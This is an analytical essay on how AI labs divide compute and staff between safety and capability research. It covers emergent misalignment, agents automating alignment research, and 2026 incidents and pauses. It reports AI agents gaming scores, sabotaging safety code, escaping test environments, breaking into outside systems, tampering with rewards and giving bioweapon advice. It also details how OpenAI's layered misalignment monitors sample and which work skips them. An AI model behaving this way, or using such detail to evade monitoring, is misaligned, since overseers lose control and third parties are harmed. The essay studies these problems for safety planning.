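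In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic cause in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, such as by making a broken program pass its tests. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks and trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. Once the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code for safety research. This matters more to a company than the original result because models often find ways to cheat, whereas nobody deliberately trains a product on insecure code.

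It is hard to judge from publications how high a priority emergent misalignment became, because they don't show how much compute the companies devoted to it. Anthropic's Roadmap has no goal on it, but DeepMind listed stopping it without changing the training data as one example of a good proxy task.

Researchers are still studying the causes of emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies a lot between questions, and that a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning could partly predict its responses afterwards. If that holds more widely, a company might be able to check for the problem before fine-tuning a model.

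### What a fixed plan would have done

Imagine that DeepMind had fixed its interpretability plans for a year in August 2024, when it released Gemma Scope.

| | Sparse autoencoders | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| How the work began | As one of the team's main goals | As a side question in another group's project |
| Evidence that changed people's minds | A cheap probe did better, and other groups had similar results | Misaligned answers rose from 0% to about 20%, and the effect appeared in several models |
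| Time to respond | Seven months from Gemma Scope to lower priority | About four months from publication to the first company studies |
| Effect of a plan fixed in August 2024 | Five more months of basic SAE research | No planned work until August 2025 |

Of the two delays, the one to emergent misalignment would have been easier to avoid. The first follow-up studies needed so little compute that a researcher with a small personal allowance, like a credit at Google Brain, could have started without asking anyone. The researchers' time was scarcer than compute, and a rigid list of deliverables could have kept them from spending it on these studies even if chips were available.

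Anthropic's study needed the company's own training environments and more computation, so a small compute allowance would have been much less useful. A company can let outsiders do some of the early exploration that needs little compute, as all three did here without meaning to. It still needs people and chips available when an outside result has implications for its own models.

For SAEs, the timing of the decisive test mattered more than the length of the plan. A one-year plan could have worked well if it had required the team to compare SAEs with a linear probe after three months and allowed it to change course. Without that test, an open-ended plan could have run much longer than a year. DeepMind's early measure, how well an SAE reconstructed the activations, kept improving and gave the team no reason to stop.

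DeepMind now recommends that researchers limit an exploratory project to a set period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that confirms what they found. They can extend the project once, again for a set period. Emergent misalignment would probably have passed such a review, because Betley's team already had the models and only had to ask them more questions. SAEs, like other methods that take months to develop, might not have passed. The DeepMind team accepts that some areas need longer periods, and says its members disagree about how much research should follow curiosity alone.

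In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that the most important breakthroughs could not have passed this kind of test, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from smaller steps. They disagreed partly about whether safety needs a deep theory of how models think or many partial protections would be enough. A company that isn't sure has some reason to fund both, as Anthropic suggested in its early argument for a portfolio of research, and to set different time limits for each.

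### The discoveries nobody hears about

The discovery of emergent misalignment is a good example of the benefits of letting researchers follow odd results, but it is famous because the research succeeded. Most people who spend two weeks on a strange observation probably find a bug, a coincidence or nothing, and they rarely write it up.

Suppose researchers make 200 such detours of two weeks each, and one leads to a finding this important. The finding then takes 400 weeks of work, or about eight years of one person's time. Readers of the published research see only the successful two weeks. The detours may still be worth making at that rate, but a company that expects half of them to succeed will be disappointed and may end the practice.

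Planned research has the same problem. In February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted that there were surprisingly few negative results on whether SAEs help with practical tasks, although many researchers were using them. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same team describes being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", which disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare them with. They could have published a positive result if they had stopped before finding that method.

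DeepMind was also unusually open about changing direction. "Most people pivot quietly," one commenter wrote in response to the December statement. We can't tell from two well-known cases whether planned or unplanned work succeeds more often, because planned lines of research that fail quietly never become examples, and those that go as expected attract little attention.

A company could record every small exploratory project when it starts, track the compute and time it uses, and add the result when it ends, even if the result is nothing. After a year or two, managers would know roughly how many exploratory projects they had run for each useful finding, which no outsider can work out from published papers.

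## When AI agents do the safety research

In the first follow-up studies of emergent misalignment, researchers' time was scarcer than compute. AI agents can ease that shortage by reading papers, proposing experiments, and writing and running the code. Because agents also run on chips, a safety team can use its compute for labour as well as experiments. With enough compute, a team can try more ideas than its members could supervise.

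### Weak teachers and strong students

Nine Claude agents did 800 hours of safety research for about $18,000. They worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Anthropic announced the results in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the details.

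A program scored each attempt by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

PGR = (*p* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct answers, and *p* is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from the weak model. If *w* is 60 per cent and *s* is 80 per cent, a method with a *p* of 75 per cent scores 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days.

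The agents' best method also worked on maths and coding problems, but another worked only on maths. The researchers then tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied it poorly, since they tried only one way of getting the model's own judgements. Still, the $18,000 bought a method for models with at most four billion parameters, and testing whether such a method works on a commercial model takes more compute and people's time.

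### Ten alignment failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents a wider range of problems, covering ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already knew how to measure.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when an attacker disguises it |
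| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
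| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then looked for a way to train the behaviour out of a small open model. Each agent proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code against the rules, which forbade using test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a newer version of the H100. A separate program scored the result and posted the score for all five agents to read. The agents then tried again, and continued for up to 48 hours.

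The score used three to five benchmarks per failure. On each one, the program worked out how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which favours methods that help on every benchmark. A method that closes 90, 90 and 0 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. The program also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

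For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the bad behaviour in almost all the simulated conversations designed to provoke it, which makes it less likely that the agents had merely learned to pass particular tests.

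In a separate trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent of the version Anthropic released. The comparison overstates the agent's success, because the agent optimised for the same kind of simulated conversation used to measure alignment. Even so, the trial was much closer to a company's real work than fixing a model with two billion parameters.

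### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the team then implemented it and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven alignment failures. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On deception, they closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for people.

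Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, because the people could not see their results and try again. That is a serious handicap in research where first attempts often fail. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A fairer test would compare the human ideas with the agents' first attempts, or let both sides revise.

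The agents' result is also the highest of about 150 scores, so luck inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of three percentage points, the top score would be about eight points too high. That is far too little to explain the difference on deception, but it could matter where the results were closer.

The cost of using agents matters for allocation even without a fair comparison between them and human researchers. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, or $300 if an H200 costs $4 an hour. The whole search therefore costs about $1,260, close to the $1,200 for eight hours of one human researcher's time at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues give. These figures leave out the literature survey, the monitoring, the scoring and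 the work people did to choose and check the benchmarks.

About three quarters of that $1,260 pays for the agents themselves. If a company guarantees a safety team chips for experiments but makes it compete for agent time, the guarantee covers the smaller share of such a project's cost.

People's ideas did not help the agents much either. The team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. Wen and colleagues had found that giving each agent a different direction made progress much faster and kept them from converging on the same few methods. Chen and colleagues tried something similar with five human ideas and saw no benefit. The later agents ran on a newer model and shared a survey of the literature, either of which might explain the difference.

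### When a score is not enough

With an automatic score, a company can use more compute to run more attempts, because nobody has to read the 149 losing methods. Agents can also exploit the score. In the weak-to-strong study, agents found that the most common answer to a maths problem was often correct, so they could score well without learning anything from the weak model. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the team reported came from the cheating attempts, but the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

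A score can also measure the wrong thing, as reconstruction did for DeepMind's sparse autoencoders. Agents would have improved that score much faster than people did, and the team might have had thousands of excellent reconstructions before anyone checked whether they were useful.

Many safety problems have no good score. One example is finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, when the researchers don't know the answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on such problems could fail even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Much of the work is hard to check, so the results may contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. The company would then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe.

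Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 20 are important and correct. If reviewers accept 90 per cent of the good ones and mistakenly accept 5 per cent of the rest, the company ends up with 18 good results and 49 bad ones. With ten times as much compute, it would have 180 good results and 490 bad ones, so each accepted result would be no more trustworthy than before. If reviewers mistakenly accepted only 1 per cent, the original 49 bad results would fall to about ten. On problems like this, better judgement is worth more than more attempts, but finding expert reviewers takes far longer than switching on more chips.

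### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a team led from Princeton University (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research that has no automatic score. The team used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and separate GPU credit. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' write-ups.

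The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents came up with hypotheses much like those of the original authors, but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they mostly added caveats instead of designing a better experiment.

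Both agents also left more than half of the $3,000 unspent and stopped with hours to spare, even though their papers did not meet their own standard. They could see how much they had left, and their instructions encouraged them to use it. A larger budget would probably have made no difference. In the studies with automatic scores, by contrast, the agents kept using compute to improve their results.

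The test was small, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the scores were low enough that mild bias probably doesn't explain them, and an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways on one of the two questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models such as Claude Opus 5. Agents may improve quickly at this kind of work, so the result is a poor basis for planning several years ahead.

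### A pull towards measurable problems

Before agents, researchers' time limited how much compute a project with a good benchmark could use. Agents remove most of that limit. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of research into hours. A manager dividing a safety team's compute will then be comparing a project that can use almost any amount and report a rising score with one whose researcher is still working out what to measure. In a review like OpenAI's, where researchers win compute with hard evidence, the first project has an obvious advantage.

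The problems chosen so far fit this pattern. In March 2026, a few months before the study of ten failures, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that trains models to avoid sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. As in the two later studies, these were problems that a program can score. Choosing them was sensible for early tests of automation, and it doesn't prove that Anthropic neglected anything else. But if these projects keep succeeding, they will be the easiest ones to expand.

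Wen and colleagues hope agents will have the opposite effect on people. They say that Anthropic has far more exciting research directions than researchers, and that time spent on well-specified problems leaves less for vaguer, riskier ones. If agents take over the well-specified problems, people can work on the rest. This could help exploratory research, provided that those people still get compute. Without it, they can't do much to investigate a puzzling observation about a large model.

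Automated safety research also depends on exploratory work. Nobody could have set agents to reduce emergent misalignment before Betley's team found it by accident, because no benchmark for it existed. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a weakness of their approach. They suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a new problem into a proper test, though a person or an agent would still have to notice those examples first.

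Some problems take a lot of computing power to study even with a good score. A failure that appears only after an agent has worked for three days takes 144 times as long to test as one that appears after half an hour, so a GPU could run ten of the long experiments in a month, compared with 1,440 of the short ones. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

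### What limits the speed of research

The best outside evidence on how much agents speed up a company's research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI probably accounts for most of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not.

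Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported much larger gains, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers such reports hard to interpret, and staff may be overestimating. But the two numbers are compatible if agents speed up only part of the work. If 55 per cent of the work goes 12 times as fast and the other 45 per cent takes as long as before, the total is 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time.

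METR looked for limits that might stop the acceleration within a year, including a shortage of compute for experiments, and found no evidence of a significant one. Anthropic's statement that it has always been short of compute can still be true, because every team may want more chips while the company as a whole has enough to keep improving its models. METR was studying capabilities, so its finding doesn't show that safety teams had enough compute or that their research sped up as much.

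METR is not confident about the limits, since its view changed several times as it learned more. Outsiders can't check its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public without the evidence that would best show whether extra compute, better agents or more people would do most for safety research.

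### Who gets the agents

AI companies put most of their research effort into capabilities, and they may well assign their agents the same way. The managers who decide which projects get chips would also decide which get agents, and they would still have products to deliver and competitors to worry about.

Safety research could fall behind capability research even if the two received equal shares of computing power. Suppose agents work ten times as fast as people and can do 90 per cent of capability research, but only half of safety research because the other half depends on human judgement. Capability research then takes 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 of the time it used to, so it goes 5.3 times as fast. Safety research takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of the time, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast. These shares are invented, but if people must do half of safety research, no number of extra agents could more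 than double its speed.

The usual reply is that a company can expand safety work very quickly once agents are good enough. Building a large team of people takes years, but a company can reassign agents almost as soon as it decides to. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes "a huge amount of work" that such agents could do testing and improving ways to evaluate AI systems. On this view, a small share of computing power for safety today matters less than the company's readiness to change it later.

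The reply is strongest for problems like the ten failures, where a complete search costs little more than $1,000 and a company gives up almost nothing to run it. It is weaker for work that needs long experiments on the newest models. Agents good enough to do that research would also be extremely valuable for capability research, so the company would have to divert them just when it had the most to lose by doing so. OpenAI's Superalignment plan also left most of its compute for later, and OpenAI disbanded the team before then.

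A company would also need benchmarks, reviewers and reliable monitoring before it moved the agents, and these take time to set up. It would have to recognise when to move them, too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that ties its plan to expand safety work to such a threshold should decide in advance who judges whether its models have crossed it.

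## When incidents overturned the plans in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its agents had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three tests in which Claude models had accessed outside computers without permission.

Plans to wait before expanding automated safety research assume that an AI company can quickly move compute and people to safety work. Both companies now had to do so at short notice.

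### What each company changed

Both companies changed how they do reinforcement learning, which uses simulated tasks called environments. The dates in the table come mainly from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and its August post on pacing. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* describes the September pause.

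| Date in 2026 | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to game its rewards |
| Early April | Anthropic | Began a company-wide security effort, to which it moved about 150 product engineers |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its training environments for about a month and repaired faulty ones |
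| July | OpenAI | Stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could run code or reach the internet |
| July to August | Anthropic | Paused outside organisations' cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
| By 18 August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold |
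| 28 August | OpenAI | Restarted the large run but held back some smaller experimental ones |
| September | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models after one reached the internet from a closed environment |

The Hugging Face incident was only one reason for OpenAI's August decisions. The company also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a model with that ability, both during development and before release.

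Anthropic's security team started the effort involving the 150 engineers in April because it thought the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Most teams had finished their part by early summer. Anthropic therefore overturned its plans because of a forecast, before it knew about any of the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the engineers alongside the July incidents, which makes their move look like a response. Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, which is where the three incidents happened. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, the earliest dates from April and went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July. Anthropic gives no exact date for halting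 the external evaluations, which it had resumed by the end of August.

Outsiders may not hear of a pause until it is nearly over. On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its pause on higher-risk environments had probably begun by then, since it lasted several weeks and was mostly over when Anthropic disclosed it on 31 August. The statement and the pause are compatible, because a model can keep training in other environments, but readers in mid-August would have thought nothing had stopped.

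OpenAI had not returned to its old pace by late autumn. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company was still pacing its work and was prepared to hold back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI does not appear to have announced when the September pause ended.

### Where the released chips went

Pausing a training run frees chips for other work. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued at OpenAI during the August pause, so many teams could have used the freed chips.

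Neither company has fully explained what it then used the chips for. Anthropic doesn't mention the subject in its August post. OpenAI said that about 85 per cent of the GPUs freed by its restrictions on Astra were soon running other models, but this figure covers only the reinforcement learning jobs it analysed. The GPUs could have been used for safety research, capability research or anything else.

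Altman was more specific about the purpose but gave no amounts. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, he told Heath (2026), "We've shifted a lot of compute, not just to alignment research," and added that some had gone to new monitoring systems. The Deep View, a newsletter, reports from the same interview that researchers moved too. Altman's statement would be true even if nine tenths of the compute went to monitoring. A pause is therefore no evidence that a company is doing more safety research, whereas a measured transfer of compute from capability work to safety, which some researchers have proposed, would be.

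A pause can even stop safety research. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to its new secure environments first, which implies that some of them had stopped along with everything else. The cyber evaluations that Anthropic halted were also safety work. When a company takes a model offline, researchers lose the help of its agents. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* reports that OpenAI had done this with another unreleased model by July, and that an employee who posts as roon said it meant giving up faster research inside the company.

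Safety teams would also find it hard to use so many chips at short notice. Suppose a paused run frees 50,000 chips for two weeks, or 16.8 million GPU-hours, worth about $34 million at $2 an hour. Those chips could run 2,500 small studies at once, with 20 chips each, but no team has 2,500 studies ready to start. A large study would use the chips more easily, but it would have to finish or stop when the paused run resumed. A safety team would gain most from a pause if it had a list of approved experiments waiting for compute.

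### Monitoring as a permanent claim on chips

The pauses were temporary, but OpenAI intends to keep the monitoring it added. According to Diario TI, the Hugging Face incident began during internal evaluations that the company conducted without its monitors for misaligned behaviour running. In August, OpenAI began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tool use, such as running code, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. By November, it was monitoring all internal deployments in which models could use tools.

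There is some evidence that this works. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the real agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this replay itself, and nobody independent has published a check of it. The September escape tested the monitors in a real incident. They detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

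OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds 20 per cent applies only to the inference being monitored, not to all the company's internal inference, as Heath points out in *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026). The overhead also varies a lot between jobs, apparently because of the system's design.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of automated checks. Small classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in a model's activations. A second model reads what they flag, along with a random 5 per cent of the rest. If the second model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, another automated investigation then compares the transcript with network records. Each layer uses more compute per case than the one before.

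Suppose, using invented prices, that some agents' work costs $100 and having the second model read all of it costs $15. If the classifiers flag 5 per cent of the work and OpenAI adds its random sample, the second model reads just under 10 per cent, which costs about $1.50. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that reinforcement learning on frontier models and staff use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the classifiers. For that work, the second model would cost the full $15. Under this design, the most closely watched research can easily cost ten times as much to monitor as other work.

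The effect of monitoring on other safety work depends heavily on whose compute budget it comes from. Suppose a company's safety teams have 100 units of compute, while agents elsewhere in the company use 200. If monitoring uses 20 per cent as much compute as the agents, it takes 40 units. Taking those from the safety budget leaves 60 for everything else. If the company then doubles its use of agents, monitoring takes 80 units and leaves 20, although nobody has decided to cut safety research. Counting monitoring against the compute budgets of the teams that run the agents would prevent this and give those teams a reason to run fewer wasteful agents.

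OpenAI absorbs the cost of its new safety monitoring instead of charging for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company has not disclosed which internal budget covers the cost.

### What an evaluation costs

The incidents also increased the demand for evaluations. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so it has to test more versions of each model. The cost of testing one version is

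tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × cost per token.

Suppose a company tests a model on 200 tasks, ten times each. If each attempt uses two million tokens at an average of $10 per million, it costs $20, and the evaluation costs 200 × 10 × $20 = $40,000. Running the evaluation on five versions of the model costs $200,000, and monitoring all those runs, at 20 per cent of their cost, adds $40,000.

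A team that is short of compute can save money by making fewer attempts, but it may then miss a dangerous ability. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100 attempts, evaluators who make ten attempts have only a 10 per cent chance of seeing it succeed. With 100 attempts the chance is 63 per cent, but the evaluation costs $400,000 per version instead of $40,000. A 1 per cent success rate would be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, so the cheaper test could be badly misleading.

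A limit on tokens can hide an ability in the same way. OpenAI tested its models on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra turned the flaws into working attacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. If an attack took Astra one million tokens and Sol three million, a limit of two million would make Sol look incapable of it. The comparison doesn't show how much better Sol would have done with a higher limit, but it is a good reason to test models at more than one.

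Gathering evidence that a model doesn't misbehave can take even more runs. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation in the July incident to see whether a model would attack the security systems around the test instead of solving the task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

If a behaviour doesn't appear in *n* independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After a hundred clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, which would be alarming in a company that runs thousands of agents. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 tests. At $20 each, these cost $60,000 for one scenario, more than the whole 200-task evaluation of one version.

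Some of the new work produces no score. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models for cyber abilities to first have the model try to escape the test environment, under close supervision and without internet access. Ideally, they should do this extensively before the evaluation begins. Anthropic also asks them to check that every task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for another way to complete it.

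Outside assessors also need computing power. Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with the compute they need for independent testing, according to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed three methods: fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial auditing. OpenAI will need compute for all three again with each new model.

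### Staff time

Reassigning staff disrupted Anthropic's plans more visibly than reallocating chips did. Besides the 150 product engineers, Anthropic moved researchers from pre-training and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. If the engineers each spent ten weeks on this work, they contributed 1,500 weeks in total, or nearly 30 years of work for one person.

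Anthropic set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work. This is a good way to handle an emergency, because the reassigned staff know what they have to finish and managers can't quietly extend a temporary measure. It would work less well for monitoring, which has to continue as long as the agents run.

Outside experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute to investigate the Hugging Face incident. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is at most 7.5 million GPU-hours. A fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 could supply that in less than five hours. A flexible pool of compute could easily cover this, but it is harder to find engineers who understand the company's infrastructure and can leave their other work.

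Extra compute also doesn't help much when people have to judge the results. By the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Its automated reviews flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using in training and reinstated them only once someone had fixed them. More chips without more reviewers would mostly have lengthened the queue of environments awaiting review.

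OpenAI's monitoring needs people at all hours. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Researchers who take turns on this duty have less time for long experiments.

### Whether urgent work crowds out exploration

In May 2026, a month into the security effort, Anthropic postponed part of a moonshot project, saying it wanted to concentrate on ordinary security improvements. This is the clearest public case that year of urgent safety work displacing exploratory work. Anthropic doesn't link the delay to the wider effort, but the timing and the stated reason are both consistent with a link.

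No similar case at OpenAI is public. Its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose 77 per cent between January and September, which suggests that safety research as a whole didn't shrink. But the share that was exploratory could still have fallen if most of the increase went to monitoring and tests.

In his commentary on OpenAI's August announcement, Mowshowitz worries that companies will design their safety work around the last incident. He accepts that monitoring alone could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But he thinks monitoring should be a backstop for when alignment fails, and that models will eventually find ways around it if a company relies on it too heavily. He quotes Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, making a similar point about secure test environments. Roon, the OpenAI employee, adds that monitoring software sometimes stops working and that people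 who read too many false alarms stop paying attention. Anthropic's experience with its reviewers makes the second problem plausible.

These are good arguments against spending everything on monitoring, but they aren't evidence that the companies added too much. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on the evaluations where its incident began, and Anthropic took three months to notice one of its own incidents. At that point, basic monitoring was probably worth more than almost any exploratory project. That advantage should shrink as coverage approaches 100 per cent, and a company should then ask whether another layer of checks is worth more than the research it displaces.

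Incidents also raise new questions for exploratory researchers. After the July incidents, Anthropic suspected that faulty training environments had taught its models to pursue a score recklessly. To test this, its researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

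The experiment built on both exploratory and routine work. Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking, which followed from the accidental discovery of emergent misalignment, had linked cheating in training to wider misbehaviour. The 80 environments came from training runs and quality checks that the company was carrying out anyway. OpenAI's monitoring system combines the two kinds of work in a similar way. According to Diario TI, one of its investigating agents looks for security problems that need a response, and another looks for behaviour that researchers might want to study.

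But following up these questions takes compute when the company has little to spare. At the end of August, Anthropic still didn't know how far its models had realised that they were on the real internet. To find out, its researchers were rerunning the tests with small changes and examining the models' internal states. That work needed chips and skilled people in the same weeks that the new monitors and repeated evaluations needed them.

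Incidents also prompt questions only about failures that somebody has noticed. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admits that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour it saw, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These should help catch a repeat, but a model that fails in a new way could pass them all.

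## Measuring and auditing the share that goes to safety

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 6 per cent of its compute for AI R&D had gone to safety work from 13 to 20 July. Safety's share of AI-driven R&D, the part that AI agents carry out, was about 12 per cent. Anthropic measured these shares itself, whereas the known shares for OpenAI's Superalignment team came from unnamed people who had worked on or near the team.

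### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae. The company measured safety's share of research compute only, excluding the chips that serve customers. If its spending on AI R&D compute roughly equals the $5.93 billion of non-customer compute that Tom's Hardware estimated for the first half of 2026, safety work took about 4 per cent of all Anthropic's compute, or about $14 million a week. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 41,000 GPUs running continuously.

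Many projects help both safety and capability. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted compute that advanced both equally as capability compute, and therefore calls its figures conservative.

Anthropic also cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of what a company invests in safety, because some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For example, if a safety researcher uses a third as much compute as a capability researcher, a company with 16 per cent of its researchers on safety will use only 6 per cent of its compute for safety. Anthropic could show how much this matters by publishing the share of its research staff who work on safety.

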